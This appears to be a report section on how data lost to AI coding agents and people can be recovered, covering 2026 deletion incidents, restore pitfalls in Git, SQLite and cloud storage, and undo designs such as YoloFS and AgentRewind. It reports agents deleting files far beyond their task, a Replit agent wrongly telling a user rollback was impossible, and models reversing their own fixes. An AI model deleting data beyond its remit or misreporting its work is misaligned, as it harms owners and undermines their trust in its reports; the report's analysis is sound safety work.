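A rule that applies only to agents also does nothing about mistakes by people, who have made most of the mistaken deletions so far. Google Cloud's ban on early purges and Microsoft's purge protection apply to everyone, so they work even when a storage service can't determine whether a request came from a person, a script or an agent, which is often the case.

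### Three losses in the autumn of 2026

News outlets reported three large losses between September and November 2026 and linked each to an AI agent, probably wrongly in one case. These losses are a useful test of whether withholding these powers would have helped.

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer later removed the post, and nobody appears to have verified the claim independently.

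InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, gives the fullest description. The project analysed historical data on stock options. The developer had asked the agent to copy the files, repair the copies and test them without changing the originals. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files.

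While clearing out the old test environment, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files when it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. It then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

D was therefore a few minutes at most, and almost any retention window would have been long enough. But the deleted files didn't go to a trash, and the project's Git history was on the same computer, where the agent could delete it too. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone, which left something more like a set of tombstones than a backup. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

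Git in principle keeps old versions indefinitely, but here the retention window ended when the agent deleted the folder that held the history. Removing the agent's permission to purge wouldn't have been enough by itself. On an ordinary filesystem, permission to delete files in a folder is also permission to purge them, so the history had to be stored somewhere the agent couldn't write.

In the October case, the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality television series. The reported deletion came only weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the series to 2027.

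*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated the deletion and found that human error had caused it, with no AI involved. This account is better supported than Aftonbladet's because TV4 gave it on the record, while Aftonbladet's sources were unnamed. TV4 did have a reason to protect its supplier, but the case shouldn't count as an agent's mistake unless better evidence appears.

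The TV4 case is still relevant to recovery because Mia Lindqvist, the channel's programme director, said the big problem was that the backup hadn't worked. A ban on purging by agents would not have helped if a person deleted the edit. A lock that applied to everyone might have saved it, and so might a routine test that revealed the broken backup before anyone needed it.

The raw footage survived, so the company could make the edit again, but Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), citing Aftonbladet, put the loss at hundreds of days of work. Noer and Roth suggest that soft deletion is unlikely to be worthwhile for files that are easy to regenerate, such as converted copies of media files. A finished edit also derives from files that still exist and might sit in the same folder as the converted copies, so people could mistake it for temporary data. Decisions about which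 data is temporary should depend on how much time and labour it would take to make the file again.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He had asked Claude to renumber the pages of an older set of notes, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Baude wrote on X that the deletion happened while he was at lunch, in a post quoted in Russian in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude* (Карпенко, 2026).

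Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that Baude got the files back through Dropbox, a service that copies a user's files to its own servers. Cross says that Baude used Dropbox's version history and that Claude couldn't reach it. Whether Claude could reach it is hard to check, because it isn't publicly known which version of Claude Baude used or how it had access to his files.

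A synchronized copy, like any replica, wouldn't have protected Baude by itself. He needed earlier versions that survived a deletion. Google found its own revision histories little help with most accidental deletions, because some remove an item's earlier versions when a user deletes it.

Baude had earlier versions of the files on another company's servers, while the September developer's were in a folder that the agent could delete. Their positions were similar in most other respects. Both had given an agent access to local files for a limited task, and both learned of the loss quickly.

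None of the three cases tests whether a retention window is long enough, because people noticed the losses quickly. Losses that take months to notice are less likely to make the news, and by then it may be hard to tell that an agent caused them. If Claude had deleted only the notes for a course that Baude wasn't due to teach again until the following autumn, he might not have looked for them until long after a 30-day window had closed.

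## What restoring brings back, and what it can destroy

A retention window keeps the old data available, but by the time someone restores it, other people may have edited the current version. Suppose that at 10:00 an agent damages the second paragraph of a shared report. At 11:00 a colleague, who hasn't noticed, rewrites the fifth paragraph. The owner finds the damage at noon and has a copy from 9:59. Restoring that copy repairs the second paragraph but also erases the colleague's work on the fifth.

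After an agent mistakenly changes a report, the owner may want the version from just before the change, or the version that would exist now if the agent had never touched it. These are the same only if nobody has changed anything since. Otherwise, restoring the earlier version erases the later work. If later changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r per day, and someone notices the mistake after D days, the chance that there is no later work to lose is e^(−rD). For a document that colleagues change once a day on average, that is 37% after one day and 5% after three. A longer retention period makes it more likely that the old copy still exists when someone needs it, but doesn't reduce the risk that restoring it will erase later work.

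### Restoring a file that someone else has edited

Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi tested this situation in November 2026 for *Can You Undo It?*, which also proposes five classes of reversibility for agents' actions. They used small, local files, databases and web forms made up for the tests. They chose each case to test a specific claim about recovery, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

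The file study tested three ways of restoring on four sample files in four scenarios, giving 48 observations. Whole-file restoration writes the saved copy back regardless of what has happened since. A guard writes it back only if the file is still exactly as the agent left it. A three-way merge uses the saved copy to remove the agent's changes while keeping changes other people made elsewhere in the file.

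| After the agent's edit | Whole-file restore | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps theirs |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four files, so restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight cases where later work existed. In the fourth scenario, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, and it did not apply the agent's edit.

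When the guard leaves a file alone, the agent's damage stays in it, and somebody has to repair it by hand. But the owner still has both the saved copy and the colleague's paragraph to work from.

A merge can also go wrong when the edits don't overlap, because it compares only the text, not its meaning. Suppose the agent changed the budget in the second paragraph from €40,000 to €4,000, and the colleague then wrote in the fifth that half of it, €2,000, was for travel. The merge would restore the €40,000 but leave the €2,000. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in agents' memory. Its method traces the claims, plans and actions that drew on a faulty memory, keeps any that have independent support, and redoes only the affected work. That requires a record of what depended on what, which colleagues who share a document don't normally keep.

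### When the old state returns and the work is gone

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools for Git and SQLite (a database stored in a single file) through 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. Repeating all the tests gave the same results.

In Git, a commit saves a set of changes as a new entry in the project's history. A soft reset can undo the newest commit by moving the branch back one entry without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, a soft reset restored everything the researchers measured.

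The soft reset did not fully restore the user's state when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work. While a merge is pending, Git keeps files that identify the other line. The reset brought back the branch, the working files and the list of changes prepared for the next commit, but not those merge files. If the user then commits again, Git records an ordinary commit, and the history no longer shows the merge. The user has little reason to notice, because the working files all look right.

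The same reset did more damage after a colleague added a commit. Because it removes the newest commit, it took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's, although the colleague's file remained on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the newest left everything in place. Git's revert command, which the researchers didn't test, would probably suit this case better, because it can undo a chosen older commit by adding a new one.

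The SQLite result was even more misleading. An agent creates a table, a colleague adds a row to it, and someone undoes the agent's action by dropping the table. This deletes the colleague's row, but a program that compared the database before the agent acted with the database after the undo would find a perfect restore, because both hold exactly the same tables and rows.

Even when no colleague was involved, dropping an agent's table that numbered its rows automatically left behind an empty internal table, which SQLite had created for the numbering. Most owners wouldn't care, but it would be untrue to say that the database was exactly as before.

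Updates turned out to be easier to reverse safely, provided that someone had saved the old value first. Suppose an agent changes Ada's email address from ada@example.org to ada@example.com. This command reverses the change only while the agent's value is still there:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET email = 'ada@example.org'
WHERE id = 1 AND email = 'ada@example.com';
```

If someone has since entered a third address, the command changes nothing. In the tests, conditional updates like this restored the right row even after a colleague had edited a different row. When the colleague had edited the same row, the updates left the newer value in place.

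| Recovery | Matches the original state? | Keeps later work? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft reset after a colleague's commit | No | No |
| Dropping the agent's table after a colleague adds a row | Yes | No |
| Reversing an update after a colleague edits another row | No | Yes |

Reversing the update gave the owner the best outcome of the three, but the result fails a comparison with the original state. Dropping the table passes that comparison even though it lost data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore call the survival of later work "a separate invariant", a condition that a recovery test has to check on its own.

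### Drafts in a closed tab

An agent that operates a web browser can destroy work just by closing a tab. Whether the draft comes back depends on the browser, on how the page stores its text and on how someone reopens it. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs with unfinished drafts in three browsers. This is what returned when they used the browser's own means of reopening a closed tab:

| Draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
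|---|---|---|
| Text box that saves nothing | Final text | Nothing |
| Text box that saves for the session only | Final text | Nothing |
| Text box that saves every change in local storage | Final text | Final text |
| Text box that saved only the first edit | Final text | First edit |
| Rich text editor that saves nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Opening the page's address afresh was worse, because in all three browsers it restored only what the page had saved in local storage. After a full restart, Chromium and Firefox recovered no more than that, and with a separate user profile they recovered nothing.

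The researchers ran Safari through its ordinary desktop interface and the other two browsers without a visible window, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. Still, an agent that reopens an address and finds an empty form shouldn't conclude that the draft is lost. An agent whose developers tested recovery in Firefox also can't assume that it works in Safari.

### Partial restores in cloud storage

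Restoring data in cloud storage can take more than one step. According to Google Cloud's *Buckets: restore*, restoring a deleted bucket brings back its settings and access policies but none of its objects. Customers who use the website can restore the objects at the same time, but the command line and the API, which agents are more likely to use, require a second operation. According to Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets*, a bulk restore started from the website may take an hour or more to begin. An agent that checks the bucket before the objects are restored could easily conclude that the data is gone.

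Microsoft calls its equivalent of a bucket a container, and *Soft delete for containers* describes a restore that returns the contents too. The word "restore" can therefore mean different things in two providers' documentation.

#### Names that someone has reused

Neither company can restore a bucket or container while a new one has its name. With Google, "you or anyone else" could have taken the name. An agent could easily block a restore this way. If a program fails because its bucket is missing, the agent might reasonably create an empty one with the same name. The program would then fill it with new data, and the owner would have to remove the new bucket before restoring the old one.

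Azure Key Vault avoids the problem, because its ban on reusing a deleted vault's name also stops anyone from blocking the vault's recovery.

#### Live objects in the way

Restoring a single object can cause a similar conflict. According to Google Cloud's *Objects: restore*, the restored object replaces any live object of the same name by default. The owner can reverse the replacement if they notice it. A caller can prevent it by setting `ifGenerationMatch` to 0, which allows the restore only if no live object has that name.

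The command for restoring many objects has the opposite default. According to Google Cloud's *Objects: bulkRestore*, it doesn't overwrite live objects, so some deleted ones may stay deleted. The operation counts as successful unless it fails to start, and a separate field, `failedCount`, gives the number of objects it couldn't restore. If an agent deletes 10,000 files and a program recreates 300 of them before someone runs the restore, the operation can count as a success with 9,700 files restored. Keeping the 300 recreated files is probably right, but a person should know about them.

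If several deleted versions of an object match the request, the bulk restore returns only the latest, which may be one the agent damaged before deleting the file. For example, an agent that overwrites a report with nonsense at 10:00 and deletes it at 10:05 leaves two deleted versions, and the restore returns the nonsense. To get the real report back, the owner has to limit the restore to versions created before 10:00.

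#### Access rules

A restored object can come back with the wrong access rules. In buckets that allow separate access lists for each object, it gets the bucket's default list unless the caller asks for its original list. A file that only two people could open might then be readable by a whole department.

Google Cloud also can't restore access policies set on individual folders, which it calls managed folders. If the owner's access came from such a policy, somebody may have to recreate it before the owner can restore the objects. Google Cloud's programming reference lists tags, the labels that customers attach to buckets, among the things that return with a bucket, but its guide warns that they might not and recommends checking.

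Deleting an Azure key vault removes its role assignments, the records of who may use it. Microsoft says that recovering the vault doesn't restore them. Programs that depend on the vault's keys can therefore fail after a recovery, even if every key is intact, until someone gives them access again.

### What has to come back first

Linked objects often have to be restored in a particular order. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts, arranges them in nested units. When an administrator deletes a unit, everything in it goes into one flat list under altered names. Microsoft's *Step 2* therefore recommends restoring one level at a time, so that each object has a parent to return to. Someone who doesn't remember how the units were nested has to work that out first.

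The optional Active Directory Recycle Bin also preserves the links between objects. According to Microsoft, a restored user automatically regains the group memberships and access rights they had just before the deletion. Without these, the restored account couldn't do much.

The recovery tool in Entra, Microsoft's newer service for cloud accounts, deals with later changes more directly. It shows each value from the backup beside the current one and lets administrators restore a single object instead of the whole set, according to a post on Microsoft's community site. A comparison like this would let the owner of the shared report see the colleague's paragraph before deciding what to put back.

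#### Atlassian's 883 sites

On 5 April 2022, a script at the software company Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. The script should have removed an outdated app from those sites, but one team had given another the identifiers of the sites instead of the app, and the API accepted either without a warning. Recovery took up to 14 days (Atlassian, 2022).

Atlassian had backups and could restore any of its data stores to an earlier point. But each store held the data of many customers, most of whom were still using it. Rolling back a whole store would have erased their recent work, much as restoring the 9:59 copy erases the colleague's paragraph. So the engineers had to extract the affected customers' data from the backups and insert it into the live stores.

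Atlassian's engineers first created a new site for each deleted one. The new sites had new identifiers, so the engineers had to update every record that contained an old identifier, both in Atlassian's systems and in other companies' apps. This method had about 70 steps, mostly in sequence, and took 48 hours for a batch of sites. At that rate, the whole recovery would have taken three weeks.

On 9 April they proposed recreating the original records with the original identifiers. This removed more than half of the steps and cut the time to restore a site to about 12 hours. The earlier method recovered 112 sites, and the new one recovered the other 771. A soft delete that keeps an object's identifier avoids most of this work, because existing references to the object still work after it is restored.

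Atlassian restored most of its main data stores to the same moment, five minutes before the deletion, so that their data would be consistent. For 57 customers, however, engineers used some older database copies, and an audit after the restoration found the mismatch.

The deletion had also removed information needed for the recovery. Most affected customers couldn't use the normal support form, because it required the address of a site that no longer existed. Atlassian struggled to reach them because the same script had deleted their administrators' contact details.

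Atlassian's main remedy was to require soft deletion for all customer data. It also required staff to plan and test how they would restore the data before running any soft deletion on live systems.

### Effects that have left the system

Restoring data doesn't take back a message that somebody has already received. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, which can't be unread. Researchers who study saving and restoring running programs have long called this the output commit problem, and *ACRFence* (2026) points out that it applies to agents too.

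Restoring a file can also trigger new actions. When Google Cloud restores an object, it sends the notification that programs use to detect new files. If a company has a program that emails each new invoice to the customer, restoring a folder of old invoices could make the program email them all again.

Retrying an action carries a related risk. Suppose an agent renews a subscription, the payment service charges the card, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, and the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 workflows with two small open models. Plain retries produced duplicate effects in 53% of 960 trials.

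The standard protection is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service can recognize a repeat. This prevented every duplicate in the three workflows whose services checked the keys. Most of the others ignored them, and duplicates across all 12 workflows fell only to 45%. Sah and colleagues check the history of effects as well as the final state, because a final balance or status may not show that the agent acted twice.

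Ding and colleagues argue that a system can't reverse an action's consequences, even in principle, unless it records them when the action takes place. The recording therefore has to be set up before the agent acts.

### An agent as the repairer

An agent that has just made a mistake may also be wrong about how to undo it. Vanlightly discusses two cases from 2025. In one, an agent from the programming service Replit deleted a live database and told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. In the other, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, didn't notice, and moved a user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in that folder. Vanlightly concludes that the error that causes the damage can also make the repair fail, so recovery may need tools and people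 outside the agent.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured this more systematically. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, restored the state just after each error, and had up to 12 models continue from there. They first checked whether each error could be repaired. They carried out a working fix for 57, proved from the environment's code that 15 had none, and couldn't tell for the other 57.

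A complete recovery meant that the model fixed the error, finished the task and damaged nothing else. In runs with a simulated user, the model also had to tell the user about the error and meet other conditions. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with repair instructions. When a fix was known to exist, it reached 54% with instructions. Telling models that they had made an error, or where it was, hardly changed how often they corrected it.

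In 18 of the 168 runs where a model had repair instructions and corrected the error, it later undid the correction. When the researchers' software applied the fix instead, the models still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A check made immediately after the restore would have missed these reversals.

Dokme and colleagues also followed 30 task histories step by step to see when repair became impossible. In the nine cases where they could pinpoint the moment, it was the mistaken action itself, so noticing the error sooner wouldn't have helped. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the task.

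Several repairs may be possible, and choosing between them takes judgement. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes that agents choose the one people would consider a good recovery. But when an agent and a colleague have changed the same line, the simplest way to find out which repair people would prefer is to ask the colleague.

### Testing a claim that an action can be undone

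Waghmare and Sufi do not think an agent should be allowed to act alone just because an undo command exists. They ask for a saved earlier state, the authority and a verified way to restore it, protection for later work, and a boundary that excludes irreversible outside effects. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats rollback as a procedure that a team must test, and recommends identifying irreversible effects before a change to an agent takes effect.

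A team can check most of this on disposable data. A claim that fails one of the tests below may still hold in a narrower form, such as "restores the file if nobody has edited it since".

| Try this | The claim holds if |
|---|---|
| Change or delete the object by each route the agent can use | The earlier version survives every time, somewhere the agent can't purge it |
| Restore it from the account that would do so in a real incident | The account still has permission and needs nothing that the deletion removed |
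| Compare the restored object with the original | Its contents, name, identifier, access rules and links match, or the claim lists the exceptions |
| Have a colleague edit something nearby before the restore | The mistake disappears and the colleague's edit stays |
| Have a colleague edit the same line or row, or reuse the object's name | The restore stops and reports the conflict |
| Delete and restore a realistically large batch | The counts match, and the job leaves enough of the retention window for someone to notice a mistake |
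| Record outgoing messages, payments and automatic jobs throughout | The restore triggers none of them, and the claim excludes any that the original action caused |
| Let the agent finish its task after the restore | The correction is still in place at the end |

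## Staging and snapshots in the agent's own tools

A harness runs every tool call the model writes, so it can save the current state before a command changes it. This makes recovery possible even if the disk, database or cloud service has no trash. Several coding agents already do this, and researchers have proposed more thorough designs. The designs differ mainly in which changes they catch, when they discard the old data, and whether the agent can access it.

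### Copying a file before changing it

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, logs every change its file tools make. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The model asks a file tool to create, change or delete a file.
2. The harness logs the operation, the file's path, the time and the file's earlier contents.
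3. The tool makes the change.
4. If the user types the undo command, the harness reverses the newest entry. It deletes a file the agent created, and writes the old contents back if the agent changed or deleted the file.

Unlike a desktop trash, the log also protects against overwriting. It holds 50 operations and drops the oldest when it is full. Bui reports that users rarely need to undo more than the last dozen or so operations. But an agent can make 50 edits in a few minutes, so the retention window gets shorter as the agent gets busier.

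The log's bigger weakness is that it doesn't record anything the agent does through the shell. Widely used products have the same gap. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains that the company's checkpoints record changes made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. In its manual for Claude Code, Anthropic warns that users can't rewind changes made by commands in Bash, a common shell. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*, the manual for another coding agent, gives the same warning, with rm and mv as examples.

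If Claude Code rewrites a chapter badly with its editing tool, the user can rewind the change, but rewinding doesn't restore a folder of chapters removed with rm. This is the same shell loophole as in the study of 290 reports, except that here it affects recovery instead of prevention. It is easy to overlook because a user who has rewound a few bad edits could reasonably assume that rewinding works for deletions too.

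### A shadow Git repository

OpenDev has a second mechanism to cover the shell. Git normally keeps a project's history in a folder called .git inside the project. A shadow repository is a separate Git store, kept somewhere else, that the harness uses only to record states. OpenDev uses it like this:

1. At each step in which the agent modifies files, the harness has Git scan the project folder and store the contents.
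2. Git returns a hash, a code that identifies that exact state, and the harness saves the hash with the session.
3. When the user asks for an undo, the harness compares the project with the saved state and finds the files that differ.
4. It restores those files from the shadow repository.

The harness checks the files here rather than the command, so it doesn't matter whether an edit tool, rm or a package installer changed them. The snapshots cover only the project folder and skip any files on the project's list for Git to ignore, so Bui overstates their reach in writing that they "make all filesystem changes reversible". Programmers use that list mostly for build output, which is easy to recreate. But Zhong and colleagues point out that ignored files are often sensitive or large, such as passwords and datasets, and those may have no other copy.

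A scheduled clean-up also removes unused data from OpenDev's shadow repository after seven days. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, keeps its experimental checkpoints only for the current session, according to its documentation, and the shadow repository disappears when the session ends. An earlier version of Anthropic's developer page on *file checkpointing* also lists a same-session limit. A user who closes the program and opens the files the next morning may therefore find damage that they can no longer use the checkpoints to undo.

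### When the successful command is the mistake

Databases undo a transaction that fails partway, and it is tempting to treat an agent's commands the same way. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, does this with a short algorithm:

1. A policy sorts the command into one of three classes: safe, unsafe or uncertain.
2. The sandbox runs safe commands, such as listing files, without a snapshot. It refuses unsafe ones, such as erasing the whole disk.
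3. Before an uncertain command, such as installing a package, it copies the workspace.
4. It runs the command and reads the exit code, a number that is zero if the command finished without an error.
5. If the exit code isn't zero, it restores the copy.
6. If the exit code is zero, it discards the copy.

The last step creates a risk of accidental deletion. Suppose a user asks the agent to remove old drafts from a folder that also holds 40 finished reports, and the agent writes a script that removes the reports by mistake.

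| What the script does | Exit code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes all 40 finished reports | Zero | The sandbox discards its copy, and the reports are gone |
| Deletes 39, then stops with an error because it lacks permission to delete the last | Not zero | The sandbox restores all 40 |

An exit code shows whether a command ran without an error, but not whether anyone wanted the result. The retention window W closes as soon as the command succeeds, so the owner has no time to notice a wrong deletion and would be better off if it had failed.

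The rule can also undo good work. A test program usually returns a nonzero exit code if any test fails. If one command builds a new version of a program and then tests it, a single failed test would make the sandbox throw the new version away.

Yan reports that the sandbox succeeded in all 80 attempts. It ran 20 read-only commands, blocked 20 destructive ones, rolled back 20 failures and kept 20 valid changes. None of these categories covers a command that runs without error but does the wrong thing. Copying the 250 MB workspace lengthened a package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives this overhead as 14.5%, but those times work out at about 39%.

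The simplest fix is to keep the copy for a while after a success. *GitHarness* (2026) goes further and saves a version after each successful turn, any of which it can restore later. Failed runs add nothing to the history. This uses more storage, but it keeps the history that someone needs after a mistake that looked like a success.

### Holding back the new version or keeping the old one

A system that keeps both the old and new versions of a file needs a rule for which one other programs see. An overlay filesystem shows them the old version. It leaves the real files alone, writes the agent's changes to a separate layer, and shows the agent the two combined. The system can then undo the changes by deleting the layer, or keep them by copying the layer onto the real files.

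Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, object to this for a shell that takes instructions in plain language. Other programs can't see the agent's work until the user commits it, and committing it gives up the ability to undo. The layers also pile up, so the computer has to search more and more of them to find a file. The proposal is to turn the overlay around:

1. The agent's command changes the real files immediately.
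2. The system stashes the old version of each changed or deleted file in a layer that belongs to that command.
3. To undo the command, the system puts the contents of its layer back.
4. To commit, it deletes the layer and frees the space.

Gyawali and colleagues compare the last step to emptying a recycle bin. This inverse overlay is probably the closest thing to a desktop trash in any of these designs. Unlike the desktop trash, it would also catch overwritten files and changes made through the shell. The system could commit the oldest layers automatically when the disk fills up. Users could undo one command without undoing later ones, or restore only some of the files it changed.

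That freedom can cause conflicts of the kind the previous section described. If one command installs a package and a later command installs a second package that needs it, undoing only the first command breaks the second package. Gyawali and colleagues suggest comparing version numbers to catch later edits to the same file, but concede that conflicts like the one between packages are harder to detect. NaSh is a design proposal, with no measurements of how well any of this would work.

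An ordinary overlay suits work that somebody will check before using it, while an inverse overlay suits work whose mistakes may be noticed late. Suppose an agent mislabels 3,000 photographs. With an ordinary overlay, the wrong labels don't reach the owner's photo program and backup software unless the owner commits them. With an inverse overlay, the labels reach those programs immediately, but the owner can still undo the command a month later if the disk has had room for the old versions. A system could also do both by holding changes back for review and then keeping the old versions for a time after the commit.

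Neither staging nor snapshots help with changes that bypass them. *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's file changes in a separate view until they are committed. It either blocks operations that would bypass this view or records that it can't recover them. The record is useful because users who rely on undo need to know when it no longer applies.

### How YoloFS stages changes

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after their study of public reports, is the most complete version of staging so far. It sits between the agent and the whole disk, and not just the project folder:

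1. The harness passes each of the agent's commands to YoloFS, which runs it with a staged view of the disk.
2. If the command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and sends the changes to the copy.
3. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS marks its path as absent. The mark works like a tombstone, and the real file stays where it was.
4. YoloFS adds each change to a journal. The agent's later commands see the new state, and other programs see the old one.
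5. When the agent has finished, the user reviews a list of the files it added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user then commits the changes, aborts them or leaves them staged for later.

Only the user can commit or abort the agent's changes. If an agent ran a command that deleted everything on the disk, the real files would survive until the user approved the long list of deletions.

Staging alone allows only one choice about a whole session. To make single commands reversible, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each one and shows the agent a summary of what changed. If the summary looks wrong, the agent can "travel" back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. The journal keeps the abandoned work, so the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened. Some older filesystems discard everything after the snapshot they restore, including the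 evidence of what happened.

A filesystem can't undo a read, so YoloFS has to control reads in advance, using what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. Each path has one of five rules, which range from allowing everything to denying everything. A folder's rule covers its contents unless something inside has its own rule. Under the "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses a command that touches the path, and the user can answer once or set a rule for the future. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

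For example, an agent might build a program that depends on a malicious package. The build command looks harmless, so the user would learn very little from a prompt about it. With YoloFS, the user sees a request to read a private key in their home folder, which is much easier to judge.

### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use this information, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. A code formatter deleted documentation, for instance, and a packaging step deleted the source code. The code responsible was in a readable script in some tasks and in a compiled program in others. They ran Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and didn't prompt the agent to look for destructive changes.

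Without YoloFS, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in one. Google's Gemini CLI did the damage in nine tasks and failed to run the command in the other two. OpenAI's Codex asked for permission in all 11, but only to run the command outside its sandbox, and it didn't mention what the command would do to the files.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks. After running the formatter, it saw that two source files had changed and two documents had disappeared. It went back to the snapshot, read the formatter's script and concluded that the script was not a real formatter.

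In the other three tasks, it saw the changes and accepted them:

| Task | What the command did | How the agent explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Copied the source code to a staging folder, then deleted the original | Normal deployment behaviour |
| Install | Overwrote two configuration files with default settings | "Safe and expected" for an installation |
| Config-fix | Reset two configuration files | Expected fixes |

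The agent had the information it needed about the files but not about what the owner wanted, so more information about the files wouldn't have helped. Each change was a plausible part of the job. YoloFS held the changes for review, so the real files were still unchanged in all 11 tasks.

The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a user would have rejected those three changes. Each project had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing folder stood out. Elsewhere in the evaluation, a session that built the Linux kernel ended with more than 100,000 files to commit, too many for anyone to read through. The user of a large project would need a summary that lists deletions and overwritten originals first. Newer models might also catch more of these side effects, with or without YoloFS.

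### Routine work with fewer interruptions

People turn off protections that get in their way, so Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, moving or deleting a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
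| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Inside the project folder, YoloFS didn't interrupt the user at all, because it could reverse anything the agent did there. Without YoloFS, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.8 times per task. Outside the folder the difference was small, at 0.9 against 1.1.

These figures count only the times the agent had to wait for a person. Staging moves some of the user's work to a review at the end of the session, which the whole design depends on, and the study doesn't measure how long that review takes. Reviewing the actual changes once is probably still better than answering a series of questions about commands, since the user can see what happened instead of having to predict it.

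YoloFS barely slowed file reads and writes. Its main practical limit is that it runs only on Linux, so it wouldn't have helped the Antigravity user or the others who lost files on Windows. It also leaves other software to resolve conflicts between sessions, such as when two agents stage different changes to the same file.

### Rewinding the agent as well as its files

An agent that goes back to an earlier version of the files may still have a long conversation full of wrong conclusions about them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the files and the conversation together. Its starting point is that errors get harder to prevent as tasks get longer. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of at least one, and a 300-step task has a 95% chance. A way to recover is then more useful than a slightly lower error rate.

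The system works as follows:

1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the system saves a checkpoint that pairs the conversation so far with the state of the workspace.
2. If the agent decides that it is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each.
3. It picks one and writes a note to carry back, saying for example which idea failed and why.
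4. The system restores the files and the conversation to that checkpoint and adds the note.
5. The agent carries on from there.

The system reads everything before the checkpoint from its log rather than rerunning the commands. This avoids the repeated payments and emails that a replay could cause.

#### The MettleBench comparison

MettleBench is a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements that the agent must meet at the same time. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that isn't met. The run ends if the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row.

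Many of the benchmark's tasks contain an ordinary step that destroys something. In one, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's Git history and also recover colleagues' work that no branch points to any more. Cleaning the history permanently deletes that work unless the agent has recovered it first. A careful agent can solve every task without rewinding.

Zhuang and colleagues compared four strategies. An agent could continue from wherever it was, or restart from the beginning with notes on its failures. Under safety review, it continued as usual but a small separate model could block each action. The last strategy was AgentRewind. These are the shares of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

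| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind beat restarting by about ten percentage points with the larger model and eight with the smaller one, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The advantage was small on short tasks and much larger on long ones.

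Safety review nearly halved the larger model's success. The reviewer was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and the system blocked an action whenever the reviewer's answer was unreadable. The result reflects that reviewer more than reviewing in general. But it shows that blocking actions can itself reduce success, which a system can avoid by letting the agent act and then undo.

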